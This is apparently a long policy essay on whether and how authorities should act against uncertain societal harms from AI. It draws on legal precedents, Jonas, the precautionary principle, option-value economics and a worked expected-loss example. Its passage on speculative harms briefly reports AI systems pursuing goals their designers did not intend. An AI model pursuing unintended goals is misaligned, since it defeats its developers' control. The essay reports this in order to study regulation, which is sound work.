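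The appeals court objected to who had written the regulations and did not reject the evidence test. NEPA remains in force, and since 2023 it has expressly required agencies to consider "reasonably foreseeable" effects. An agency can keep the 1986 wording in its own procedures, but no government-wide regulation now requires this. The council's new guidance is also narrower. According to Harvard EELP's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews* (2026), it advises agencies that they need to consider only the "proposed action at hand", and not effects from projects at other times or places. This advice would be a poor model for AI, because much of the possible harm comes from the combined effects of many separate uses.

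Some critics thought even the old rule required too little. Tsuda, a lawyer, argues that courts and agencies have read NEPA as giving no coherent instructions about unlikely catastrophes. He proposes limiting what agencies may do where a wrong prediction would do the most harm.

### An office for early indications

In 1972 the US Congress passed the Technology Assessment Act, which created the Office of Technology Assessment to advise Congress and gave it a duty to look ahead that did not depend on any evidence of harm. The office's basic function, according to the text of the Act in its *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, was to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. This duty was not confined to health or the environment. In 1985, for instance, the office published a study of how computers would change office work.

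The Office of Technology Assessment had no power to restrict anything. It reported to a board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, and Congress could ignore its findings. It produced about 750 publications in more than two decades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 and promised to shrink the government. In 1995 they cut off the office's funding of roughly $20 million a year. Critics complained that the office duplicated the work of other agencies and that its reports, which often took more than a year, arrived too late for the votes they were supposed to inform. Some Republicans also thought it favoured the Democrats.

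Congress did not repeal the Act. Two years after the office closed, the U.S. Code's *Congressional findings and declaration of purpose* (1997) still contained the finding that the consequences of technology must be anticipated "to the fullest extent possible". The legal duty remained after the only body that could carry it out had closed. AISI is similarly exposed, since no statute protects its research if ministers lose interest.

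The complaint about speed would also be more serious for AI, because a report that takes eighteen months to write may describe a model its developer has already retired. It could still be useful for studying slower changes, such as whether firms have stopped training junior staff.

### How AI compares

The older cases involved different kinds of doubt, and so do the societal risks from AI.

| Danger | What investigators had established | What they could not show |
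|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics in feed | Studies supported the spread of resistance to people | How often it spread |
| Leaded petrol | Lead is poisonous, and exhaust fumes add to people's exposure | How much illness came from petrol |
| Benzene | High exposure causes leukaemia | How dangerous 10 parts per million was |
| Waste in Campania | Widespread pollution and more cancer in the area | Which illnesses the waste had caused |
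| AI and elections | Conversations with AI change people's attitudes | Whether they would change a result |
| AI and junior jobs | Young workers' employment has fallen behind in exposed occupations | How much of this AI caused, if any |
| Gradual loss of influence | Some steps, such as job losses, can be measured | Whether one step leads to the next |

Persuasion is the closest match to the antibiotics case. Experiments show that the effect exists, but its size outside the laboratory is unknown. Antibiotic resistance is almost permanent, whereas most of the attitude change that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had faded when they questioned participants again. That makes early restriction harder to justify, except shortly before an election, because the winner stays in office even after voters' attitudes revert.

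Economists can see a change in junior jobs but disagree about its cause. In the antibiotics and lead cases, the judges knew the cause but not the size of its effect. Their rulings therefore give little support for restricting AI to protect graduates, but the Commission's duty to find answers would suit the junior jobs problem well.

People could also lose more from a ban on a general-purpose model than from a ban on a feed additive. Pigs took a little longer to reach slaughter weight without virginiamycin, but programmers, doctors and pupils could all lose a tool they rely on if an authority banned a leading AI model. A proportionate measure would therefore more often limit particular uses than ban the model.

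AI models are also replaced more quickly. Pfizer waited almost four years for its judgment on virginiamycin, which remained the same substance throughout. A court that took as long over an AI model would probably be ruling on a product that nobody used any more. Its reasoning could still guide later decisions, but the developer's or the public's loss in the meantime would be hard to undo.

### When an authority must act

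Pfizer's case established that the Council was allowed to ban virginiamycin, but not that it had to. If the governments had voted to leave the drug in animal feed, the judgment would have given a worried patient no way to force a ban.

EU medicines law at that time did impose a duty to act, but only once there was stronger evidence. The judgment in case T-76/00 quotes a directive under which national authorities "shall suspend or revoke" permission to sell a medicine that "proves to be harmful". The judges also described the precautionary principle as requiring authorities to act against specific potential risks. But manufacturers had brought the case, and the judges annulled the Commission's order to withdraw the medicines, so they did not make any authority act.

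American environmentalists had more success with lead. The Natural Resources Defense Council sued to make the EPA set a limit on lead in outdoor air. The EPA accepted that lead harmed health and came from many sources, but argued that it could still choose whether to set a limit. In 1976, a federal appeals court in New York held that the agency had to set one once it had reached those two conclusions. The EPA did so two years later.

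A duty to act once a harm is found gives an authority a reason not to look for it. A separate duty to inquire, with deadlines and published results, would make it harder to avoid looking. The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) comes close to such a duty. People affected by a project can sue over a careless study, and a court can order the agency to redo it. But the Supreme Court held in 1989 that NEPA doesn't oblige the agency to choose the safest option.

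A graduate who cannot find a first job would struggle to use any of these routes to make an authority act on AI. The right to life does not cover her career, and a company that releases a model is not a federal agency approving a project. She could rely on a finding, as the campaigners did with lead, but only if a statute turned findings about AI and employment into duties. None of the EU, California or Britain has such a statute.

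## The case for acting before a harm can be measured

The law often lets an authority act against an uncertain harm but rarely requires it to. People who think authorities should act anyway draw on moral philosophy and the economics of decisions that are hard to reverse.

### Jonas on power and foresight

The best-known moral argument comes from Hans Jonas, a German-born American philosopher whose book *The Imperative of Responsibility* appeared in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. Jonas (1972) had already set out the main steps in *Technology and Responsibility*. He argued that older moral rules, such as loving one's neighbour, concerned people who lived at the same time and dealt with each other directly. Ordinary good sense was enough to follow them, and nobody blamed a well-meaning person for effects that came to light long afterwards. The effects of modern technology spread across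 the planet, accumulate and often cannot be undone. Jonas concluded that knowledge of those effects had become "a prime duty", and that it must match the reach of human action.

He accepted that foresight will never fully match technical power, because people learn to build things faster than they learn to predict the results. He thought ignorance of a technology's ultimate effects was a further reason for restraint, "the second best to the possession of wisdom itself". He also doubted that elected governments would show that restraint unprompted, since they answer to people who can vote and complain now. "The non-existent has no lobby", he wrote. In the invented case, officials would hear from employers who want the model this year, but not from people who might have started as junior clerks in 2040.

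The book turns this into two duties: to picture a technology's long-range effects using the best available science, and to let that picture affect one's feelings. According to Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a "strong" normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, Jonas thought that people readily fear a danger to themselves but feel little about a danger to strangers who are not yet born, so they have to work at feeling that fear. He called the method a "heuristics of fear". Ferguson connects "heuristic" with its Greek root, meaning "to discover", because Jonas believed that people find out what they value when they imagine losing it. For example, someone who cannot define personal autonomy may still recoil from a description of a town where everybody asks the same AI assistant how to vote.

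From this Jonas drew a practical rule, quoted in Dinneen's *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (2014): "give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". The rule rests on what is at stake and how little anyone can predict, not on a claim that bad forecasts are more often right. Evolution proceeds by small steps and can survive many mistakes, whereas technology takes large steps and soon gathers momentum, leaving little time for correction. Jonas accepted that everyone gambles a little with other people's interests, as drivers do each time they set out, but he held that nobody may gamble with "the existence or the essence of man as a whole". He allowed that a leader might take an enormous risk to escape an equally enormous evil, but not merely to make life better. Claremont Review of Books' *technology philosophy and faith* reads this as an attack on "rampant meliorism",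 the belief that people must improve the human lot at all costs.

The rule applies only to threats to humanity as a whole, which makes it much narrower than it first appears. A fall in junior hiring or one distorted election would hurt many people without threatening humanity's existence or essence. The gradual loss of human influence over institutions could qualify, if the ability to govern themselves is part of what makes people human. Jonas worried more about slow dangers like this than about sudden ones. He expected ordinary fear to help prevent nuclear war, but thought a catastrophe that built up through normal production and consumption would be harder to stop.

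Jonas is often credited with the idea behind the precautionary principle, but his position is more extreme. Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, points out that the legal principle allows provisional measures, which officials adjust as the science improves. Jonas believed that some uncertainty would never go away. He treated the duty to the future as absolute and thought the mere possibility of a catastrophe was enough to justify action. The European judges who upheld the ban on antibiotics in animal feed expressly rejected that standard.

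Ferguson raises several objections that Jonas largely left unanswered. Fear can paralyse people or drive them into denial, and reasoned argument may persuade them to care about future generations without frightening them. Jonas also didn't say who should be afraid, or how much, so his demand for fear seems to apply to children as well as ministers. The most serious political objection is to the passages where Jonas wrote that a well-informed tyranny might be better than a democracy at imposing sacrifices. Dinneen defends him by arguing that those passages were meant to frighten people so that they would change willingly while they still can. That reading is hard to reconcile with Jonas's memoirs, quoted by Ferguson, in which he repeated that survival would require certain limits on freedom.

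A more practical difficulty for a regulator is that both sides may predict disaster. If one expert predicts that a model will erode self-government and another predicts that a ban will hand control of AI to a dictatorship, Jonas's rule gives the regulator no way to choose between them. His argument is more convincing as a case for a duty to inquire, because anyone with great power over other people's future has a reason to study how they are using that power, whatever the experts predict.

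### Kolt's advice to AI regulators

The legal scholar Noam Kolt makes a less demanding case in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, written soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A "black swan", in the sense popularised by the writer Nassim Taleb, is an extreme event that is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards, such as the financial crisis of 2008. Kolt expects AI to cause some, and he argues that the market won't prevent them, because developers are under pressure to outpace their rivals and don't pay for harm that is spread across society. At the time, only about 2 per cent of papers at the leading AI conference dealt with safety.

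Kolt gives three reasons for acting early: prevention can cost much less than repair, it can leave society free to choose differently later, and some harms are too large for compensation to put right. In his example, an attack on AI systems that control air traffic kills thousands of people and starts a war. The example supports the third reason well, but existing frameworks already try to cover sudden disasters of this kind. The slow loss of junior jobs would be a harder test, because governments can compensate people for lost wages.

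He gives regulators five principles. The first is to anticipate large-scale harm to society, which requires current information. Regulators could measure the abilities of leading models themselves, make developers disclose audit results, or protect and reward employees who report dangers. The second is to use several measures that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. For example, chip makers might vet their customers while developers limit what users can do with a model. He would even like several regulators to compete.

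The third principle is that regulation should keep working as AI systems multiply. Kolt thinks requiring human oversight wouldn't meet it, because there aren't enough people to check decisions made at high speed. He also thinks the cost could put cheap AI services out of reach of the people who most need them. He would put more money into automated auditing. The fourth principle is that authorities should test their own rules. They could offer the public rewards for finding flaws in AI systems, randomly assign different rewards to different groups, and plant some flaws to see whether anyone reports them. The fifth is to give worst-case outcomes more weight when comparing the costs and benefits of a rule.

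Most of this is inquiry and preparation, so Kolt's case doesn't depend on a forecast as grave as Jonas's. His principle of anticipation can apply even to unpredictable events, because an authority can prepare without knowing which harm will occur. It can recruit economists and secure access to data before it knows which harm they will study, just as a hospital can keep spare beds without knowing which disease its patients will have. This preparation is less useful against a harm that the authority's data don't cover, as incident reports don't cover hiring.

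Part of Kolt's criticism of the law is also out of date. He objected that the EU's draft AI Act treated AI as a product safety issue and protected individual consumers but neglected social and political institutions. The adopted Act's definition of systemic risk covers society as a whole, but his objection still applies to rules that count only the damage from a single incident.

### The three settings of the precautionary principle

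Kolt thinks the precautionary principle neglects what people lose when they go without a technology, so he does not base his case on it. Whether his objection is fair depends on the version of the principle. The philosopher Neil Manson showed in 2002 that the many versions share a structure: if an activity might cause a harm of a certain gravity, and the evidence for the link reaches a certain level, then decision-makers should apply a certain remedy. Drafters can make each of these three parts more or less demanding.

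Governments agreed to a mild version of the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a United Nations statement on the environment. A group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners wrote a stronger version in Wisconsin in 1998, the Wingspread Statement. The table compares both with the European Commission's guidance of 2000 and with Jonas's position.

| Version | How grave the harm must be | How strong the evidence must be | What follows |
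|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty | Doubt is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures |
| Commission guidance | A potentially dangerous effect on health or the environment | A scientific evaluation that gives reasonable grounds for concern | A proportionate measure, open to review |
| Wingspread Statement | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Some causal links may remain unproven | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on those who want the activity |
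| Jonas | A threat to humanity's existence or essence | A real possibility | Do not take the gamble |

The Rio version of the precautionary principle mostly stops governments from using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. If governments extended it from the environment to employment, a minister could not refuse to survey clerical employers solely because economists still disagree about AI and hiring. The most demanding version would ban any activity for which someone could describe a possible harm.

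The settings also affect one another, since a less burdensome remedy needs less evidence to justify it. Experiments show that conversations with AI change people's attitudes. This finding might justify labelling AI campaign messages, even though nobody has shown that such messages change election results. The same finding would be a weak basis for keeping a leading model off the market. There is therefore no general answer to whether the precautionary principle is right.

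### Does precaution forbid everything?

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the most influential objection to the precautionary principle in his book *Laws of Fear* (2005). He largely accepts mild versions, such as the one in the Rio Declaration, but thinks strong versions give no guidance because every option carries risks. If a medicines regulator keeps a new drug off the market until it has more data, it protects some patients from side effects but leaves others without treatment. A strong precautionary principle would forbid both approving the drug and withholding it.

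The hypothetical model raises the same problem. It might distort the election by persuading voters at scale, so the principle forbids its release. But delaying its release might also distort the election, because large parties can pay speechwriters and small ones would have relied on the model. Since nobody can rule out either harm, officials who applied the principle consistently would find every option forbidden, including doing nothing.

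Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they apply the principle to only one set of risks. They notice dangers that come easily to mind, and they feel losses more strongly than benefits they never received. A model that misleads voters makes the news, but few people hear about a tenant who lost a dispute because she could not afford a lawyer and had no AI to help her. Kolt makes a similar point with examples from the pandemic. Some lockdowns did harm by reducing access to health care, while government intervention greatly sped up vaccine development.

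Two philosophers have replied by making the principle more exact. Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), limits the situations in which it applies. He starts from maximin, a decision rule that compares only the worst outcome of each option. Kolt quotes Sunstein's formulation, "choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome". Someone who always followed maximin would never cross a road, because the worst result of crossing is death. Gardiner therefore borrows three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and adds one of his own:

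- Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they reject have outcomes that nobody could accept.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Crossing a road fails at least the first condition, since accident statistics exist. The loss of junior jobs fails the third, because a government can soften it with training, benefits or public employment. A permanent loss of human control over institutions satisfies the first and third. But the second is hard to satisfy for a technology that might cure diseases, because people care a great deal about that gain. Experts also disagree about whether the danger is realistic. Gardiner's version therefore avoids Sunstein's objection but may not apply to many of AI's societal risks. Sunstein's own view is similar. According to Kolt,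 he considers maximin generally wrong for public policy but useful in some cases where nobody can assign probabilities.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel limits the principle by requiring remedies to be proportional, which for him means consistent and efficient. To be consistent, officials must judge the remedy by the same standards as the original danger. If they would ban a model because it could possibly cause harm, they must also reject the ban if it could possibly cause harm. They must then either demand better evidence about both or choose a milder remedy. To be efficient, they must choose the least costly remedy that passes the consistency test.

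Suppose the officials require at least one good experiment as evidence. Experiments show that AI changes attitudes, but none shows that a labelling rule would damage the election, so the rule passes. Delaying the release would also pass if nobody had good evidence that the delay would do comparable harm. The label would then be the more efficient choice, provided it gave voters enough protection.

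Steel's test answers the objection that the precautionary principle must contradict itself. But it doesn't always produce a decision, because the evidence that acting would cause grave harm may be as good as the evidence that not acting would. The principle can then support only remedies that don't carry such a danger themselves. A survey of employers almost always passes the test because it is unlikely to do anything worse than waste some money, while a ban on a widely used model will fail more often.

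### Keeping options open

Economists have reached a similar conclusion by studying irreversible decisions. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area, for instance by flooding a valley for a dam. Suppose the dam is worth 10, and the valley, if left alone, has a one-third chance of being worth 24 and a two-thirds chance of being worth nothing. The unspoilt valley is worth 8 on average, so a simple comparison favours the dam.

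But suppose that scientists will know the valley's value in a year. If the government waits, it can keep the valley if it turns out to be worth 24 and build the dam if the valley is worth nothing. Waiting is then worth a third of 24 plus two thirds of 10, or about 14.7. The extra 4.7, minus any loss from a year's delay, is the value of keeping the choice open. Arrow and Fisher showed that this value exists even for a government that doesn't mind risk at all. It exists because the government can postpone building the dam but can't undo it.

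Regulators have a reason to delay irreversible steps when useful information is on its way. The obvious example in AI is publishing a model's weights, which the developer cannot recall. An authority that asked for a three-month delay while testers finished their work would keep open the choice between publishing the weights and withholding them.

Rules can also be hard to reverse. If a government bans a use of AI, firms may close, engineers may move abroad, and companies that benefit from the ban may lobby to keep it. A legislature that expects better evidence soon therefore has a reason to delay the ban. So Kolt's claim that early action preserves future choices holds for only some measures.

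In a 2003 study of the economics of the precautionary principle, Christian Gollier and Nicolas Treich found that ordinary economic reasoning can justify precaution when decision-makers expect to learn more and the damage would be hard to undo. But the prospect of better information can also be a reason to delay an expensive, irreversible investment in prevention until its value is clearer. Which effect is larger depends on the costs, how much people will learn, and their attitude to risk.

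Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman applied this reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, first circulated in 2023. In their model, a new technology raises productivity in many industries but may cause a disaster, and nobody knows at first whether it will. Industries that have adopted it may be unable to switch back if the disaster comes. As time passes without a disaster, society becomes more confident that none will occur. The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and usually faster later. Unregulated firms adopt it too quickly because they receive the profits but bear only part of the damage.

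Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster improvement can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly, if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. People usually assume the opposite, but in this case rapid progress also increases the damage a disaster would do, so it becomes more valuable to learn about the danger before most industries depend on the technology. They also find that a single rule for all industries generally doesn't achieve the best outcome. That favours stricter limits where failure would do the most damage, for example in electricity supply, and looser limits on tools for writing advertisements.

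Their model suits dangers that would cause a recognisable event. It fits a slow loss of autonomy less well, because twenty years without a disaster would not show that people had kept their autonomy. Some societal harms also appear only once use is widespread, so a slower rollout would delay both those harms and the evidence of them.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has a probability p of causing a harm of 100, in whatever unit officials use to compare gains and losses. The officials have three choices.

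Regulators can restrict the model now. This gives up benefits worth 4 and prevents the harm entirely, so the total loss is 4 whatever p is.

The officials can wait until they know whether the danger is real. If it is, half of the harm, a loss of 50, will already have occurred, and the restriction will add a loss of 4. If it is not, there is no loss. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the expected loss is p × (50 + 4), or 54p.

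They can also prepare by collecting data and drafting a rule in advance, which costs 1. If the danger is real, they notice it sooner and act faster, so only a tenth of the harm occurs instead of half. The expected cost is 1 + p × (10 + 4), or 1 + 14p.

Preparing is better than waiting when 1 + 14p is less than 54p, which means p is above 1/40, or 2.5 per cent. Restricting is better than preparing when 4 is less than 1 + 14p, which means p is above 3/14, or about 21 per cent. Preparing is the best of the three choices when p is between those two values.

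This assumes that officials can lift the restriction as soon as they learn that the model is harmless. If a needless restriction instead stays in force and costs 16 more, the expected cost of restricting is 4 + 16 × (1 − p), or 20 − 16p. For restricting to be better than preparing, p must then exceed 19/30, about 63 per cent.

| Probability of harm | Wait | Prepare | Restrict, can be lifted | Restrict, cannot be lifted |
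|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 1.1 | 4 | 19.8 |
| 5% | 2.7 | 1.7 | 4 | 19.2 |
| 10% | 5.4 | 2.4 | 4 | 18.4 |
| 30% | 16.2 | 5.2 | 4 | 15.2 |
| 70% | 37.8 | 10.8 | 4 | 8.8 |

Officials who refused to guess at p could apply maximin, which selects the option with the least bad worst outcome. This rule doesn't always favour restriction. The largest possible loss is 54 from waiting and 15 from preparing, both when the danger is real. A restriction that officials can lift never leads to a loss of more than 4, so maximin recommends it. If they can't lift the restriction, it leads to a loss of 20 when the model turns out to be harmless, and maximin recommends preparing instead.

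### What drives the result, and what is unknown

The calculation does not need an exact probability, because an official who can't decide whether p is 5 or 15 per cent should prepare in either case. But she does need some reason to think that p lies within that range. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that for some AI technologies nobody can calculate either the probability or the size of the harm. This is a fair claim about the gradual loss of human influence, but it is too pessimistic about harm to jobs, where payroll records at least limit the plausible answers. Researchers can narrow p when data are scarce, although their methods produce judgements rather than measured frequencies.

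The speed of the harm matters as much as its probability. If only 5 of the 100 occurred while the officials waited, and preparation cut that to 1, waiting would be best up to a probability of 25 per cent, and restricting would be best only above 60 per cent. Nobody knows how quickly most societal harms from AI would build up. A manipulated election could do its damage in a day, while a profession that stopped training juniors might not run short of experienced staff for ten years.

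Preparation also has to prevent enough of the early loss to be worth choosing, which in this example means at least 27 per cent. If the officials spent their 1 and still lost 40 before they could act, preparing would not be the best choice at any probability. They should then wait if p was below about 7 per cent and restrict if it was above. An authority can easily spend its budget on reports that no minister reads, so the existence of an office is weak evidence that a country is prepared.

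The cost of the restriction is also unknown. Barring a model from one kind of campaign message might cost very little, but banning a leading general-purpose model could cost far more than 4. At a cost of 40, restricting is better than preparing only above 78 per cent, even if officials can lift the ban at once. A restriction may also fail to prevent the harm if users can switch to a similar model from abroad. The public would then lose the benefits and still suffer much of the damage.

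Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that the evidence will become clear if regulators wait, which has not yet happened for junior hiring. Suppose there is only an even chance that it ever does, and that without clear evidence nobody acts and the full harm of 100 occurs. The expected loss from waiting rises to 77p, and the expected loss from preparing rises to 1 + 57p. Preparing is then almost never the best choice, and a restriction that officials can lift has the lowest expected loss once p exceeds about 5 per cent.

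Supporters of early restriction are right that clear evidence may never arrive. However, the same lasting doubt would make a temporary restriction hard to lift, and possibly permanent, since nobody could show that the model was harmless. If a needless restriction therefore leads to the extra loss of 16 half of the time, preparing is best between 5 and about 17 per cent.

Legislators can partly control this last problem by writing an expiry date into a restriction, so that it ends unless they vote to renew it. They can also estimate the cost of preparing fairly well, because it consists mainly of salaries and data collection.

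The size of the harm is much harder to estimate, and it can outweigh everything else in the calculation. If the harm is 10,000 instead of 100 and the other costs stay the same, restricting is better than preparing once p exceeds about 0.3 per cent, or about 1.9 per cent if officials can't lift the restriction. Jonas would have rejected the calculation for a threat to humanity's existence, because he thought no benefit could justify the gamble. Someone who accepts it can reach almost any conclusion by choosing a large enough harm, unless something also constrains the choice of p. At one chance in a million, waiting is still the best option even for a harm of 10,000.

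## The objection that the harms are speculative

The worked example began with a probability that nobody has measured, and many opponents of early action would reject it for that reason. They call the harms speculative. A harm is speculative if somebody claims it is possible but has neither observed cases nor a tested account of how it would happen, although people disagree about how much support a claim needs before the harm no longer counts as speculative.

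The word "speculative" fits a gradual loss of human influence, which nobody has observed, much better than it fits AI persuasion, which researchers have measured in experiments. Critics also use the word for at least five different complaints, and a good answer to one may not answer the others.

### No basis for a probability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticise "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, first published in 2024, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

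A forecaster can estimate the probability of extinction through AI by counting past cases, as a car insurer does with similar drivers, but no past event is similar enough. She can also derive the probability from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts, can use them to work out how often large ones occur, and can estimate how large an impact must be to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress or politics. Otherwise, she can offer her own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

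Those judgements vary widely. In a forecasting tournament that began in 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 per cent or less. Participants had months to persuade each other and were offered money for succeeding, but few changed their minds. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, quoted in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), says predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless".

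A forecaster's track record is also weak evidence that their estimates of rare dangers are accurate. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and a second does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. For a one-in-a-million danger, the second forecaster's estimate is ten thousand times too high. But if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two disagree about only one event in a hundred, and the scoring penalty for those errors is so small that luck on the other events hides it. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling the two apart reliably would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another.

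They object most strongly to governments using such numbers to justify burdensome restrictions, like a ban on publishing model weights. They write that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject".

The law professor Matthew Tokson argues in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) that a rule against regulating speculative harms would invalidate many existing laws. Governments acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification when they could only estimate the risks. He also thinks forecasters can break human extinction into parts that have precedents, estimate the probability of each part, and multiply the probabilities. AI already outperforms people in narrow fields such as chess, existing systems have pursued goals that their designers didn't intend, and more capable species have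 driven others extinct.

Multiplying the probabilities also compounds their errors. Suppose someone gives the three parts probabilities of 30, 10 and 10 per cent, each assuming the earlier ones have happened. The result is 0.3 per cent, but if each figure could be three times too high or too low, the true answer could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 8 per cent. Breaking the problem up shows people where they disagree, but it doesn't produce a number that a minister could safely use in a cost-benefit calculation.

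Tokson is right that the lack of a number is no reason to treat a danger as small. He recommends maximin instead, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case, but as Sunstein points out, a restriction can have a terrible worst case too. Narayanan and Kapoor face a similar problem when they write that restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk of extinction. A reader commented under their essay that people who think nobody can estimate this risk have no basis for being so sure.

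This objection succeeds against using p(doom) as an input to policy. It is a much less effective argument against studying AI's effects on jobs or elections, because Narayanan and Kapoor exempt forecasts of economic effects and accept weaker justification for cheaper measures, such as preparing for economic disruption. Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, the 2026 republication of their essay, adds that quantifying forecasts is generally good and that the problem is specific to forecasts of extinction.

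*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a partial remedy. A project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has AI systems predict disasters of various sizes, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. People can observe whether the smaller ones happen. But a forecaster who does well on accidents that kill a thousand people may still be badly wrong about one that kills everybody.

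### When "if" turns into "then"

An argument can also exaggerate a danger without giving it a number. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann noticed this in ethicists' debates about what nanotechnology might do to human bodies and minds. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) describes sentences that begin with a possibility and end with a consequence presented as needing attention now. By the end, the reader has forgotten that the starting point was only a possibility.

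His clearest example concerns ageing. One can reasonably say that if doctors could ever stop people ageing, withholding the treatment might be comparable to murder. Some enthusiasts shortened this to claim that anyone who questions research on immortality is already complicit in murder. Someone might argue similarly about AI, treating a forecast as settled: "If AI takes over most office work, income tax will collapse, so ministers must replace it now."

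The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson looked for a way to assess "mere possibility arguments", which rely only on the fact that something could happen, instead of dismissing them. *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson 2005) found that standard risk analysis had little to contribute on nanotechnology, because specialists had designed its tools for other kinds of problem. *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies* (Hansson 2011) proposed five steps for assessing mere possibility arguments.

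One worry is that companion chatbots will leave teenagers unable to manage real friendships. The assessor first looks for possibilities that point the other way, such as shy teenagers practising on a chatbot and then making more friends. Scientists then examine the claims and may refute some or make them more specific. The third step is a pair of symmetry tests, since a bare possibility gives little reason to act if an equally good argument supports the opposite. Fourth, the assessor considers how novel the technology is, whether its effects could spread without limit in space or time, and whether it interferes with a complex system. Companion chatbots are new, reach many countries at once and affect something as complicated as adolescence, so the worry deserves some attention.

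In the last step, she imagines looking back on her decision and chooses one she could defend however things turned out. An official who had surveyed teenagers before the chatbots spread could defend the survey in either case. She would find a ban harder to justify to the shy teenagers.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on AI, responds to criticism like Nordmann's in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He concedes that forecasters have raised false alarms, which he blames on predicting a technology's effects from the technology alone. He proposes staying within a "technological horizon", the possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they know about current AI and institutions. Within that horizon, he asks what would become more likely if AI gained a certain ability, without predicting that it will.

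For example, AI agents that carry out long tasks unsupervised might remain unreliable for years, match a competent office worker or far surpass one. Lazar can identify a hazard without predicting which will happen. Large technology companies already control the platforms the agents would run on, so capable agents would tend to concentrate power further. A regulator could respond to that hazard without forecasting when such agents will arrive, perhaps by drafting rules that let users choose their own agent.

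Lazar credits this kind of work with an early success. Researchers showed that machine-learning systems used to make decisions about people could discriminate against minorities, and he thinks the damage has been smaller than feared because they warned developers in time. He may be right, but supporters of a mistaken warning could also say that it prevented the harm, so his claim needs evidence that developers changed their systems in response.

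His horizon can also be stretched. He includes AI that would transform every sector of society, while accepting that reasonable experts disagree. A list of hazards without probabilities can grow indefinitely, and it gives an official with ten researchers no way to decide what they should study first.

Nordmann allows for reasonable extrapolation too. He treats global warming differently from immortality because, in a physical model, the warming follows from conditions people have already created. He also thinks critics can legitimately examine a vision of the future if it underpins research being funded today. The automation of office work clearly meets that condition, since developers are spending heavily on it and employers are buying the results. One of his examples of a far-fetched "if" also seems less far-fetched now. In 2007 he listed the idea that machines might act so independently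 that lawmakers would have to change criminal codes. Nobody has put a machine on trial, but lawyers now have a practical reason to ask who is responsible when AI agents break into a company's computers.

The remaining part of Nordmann's objection is that anyone who warns of a chain of events should state every "if" in it and how well each is supported. A warning about junior jobs has one major "if", which is whether AI caused the decline in hiring, while a warning about gradual disempowerment has several, some of which depend on decisions that voters and governments have not yet made.

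### Costly rules and strong evidence

Even a clearly stated warning may be too weak to justify an expensive rule, because the severity of an outcome is a poor guide to its probability. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* argues that the prospect of extinction distorts risk assessment, since almost any cost looks tolerable by comparison.

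The commentary uses the Manhattan Project as a model. In 1942 some of the project's scientists wondered whether an atomic explosion could set off a reaction that would burn through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reaction would release energy faster than the atmosphere could lose it. They found that it would not, and the first test went ahead in 1945.

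This is a good model of how to treat a frightening hypothesis, but it doesn't support waiting. The people who wanted to set off the bomb first checked that it was safe, rather than asking those who were worried to prove that it was dangerous. Like the California report's nuclear example, this case also relied on a theory that has no counterpart for AI's effects on employment or democracy.

The core of the objection is still sound. A burdensome restriction needs a higher probability of harm to justify it than preparation that imposes little burden, as the earlier worked example showed.

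Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, including Narayanan, took roughly this view in a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They wrote that if policymakers choose "highly committal" policies, the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They asked for research on marginal risk and a blueprint matching possible future conditions to policy responses.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) offers the most detailed criticism. It argues that a high standard of evidence favours whatever is easy to study. Developers can readily test whether a model insults an ethnic group and train it not to. The model's subtler associations with that group are harder to detect and can persist after the training. Many tests designed to measure a model's harmlessness turned out mostly to reflect its general ability. A model's social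 effects are even harder to study, because a laboratory is so unlike the places where people will use the model.

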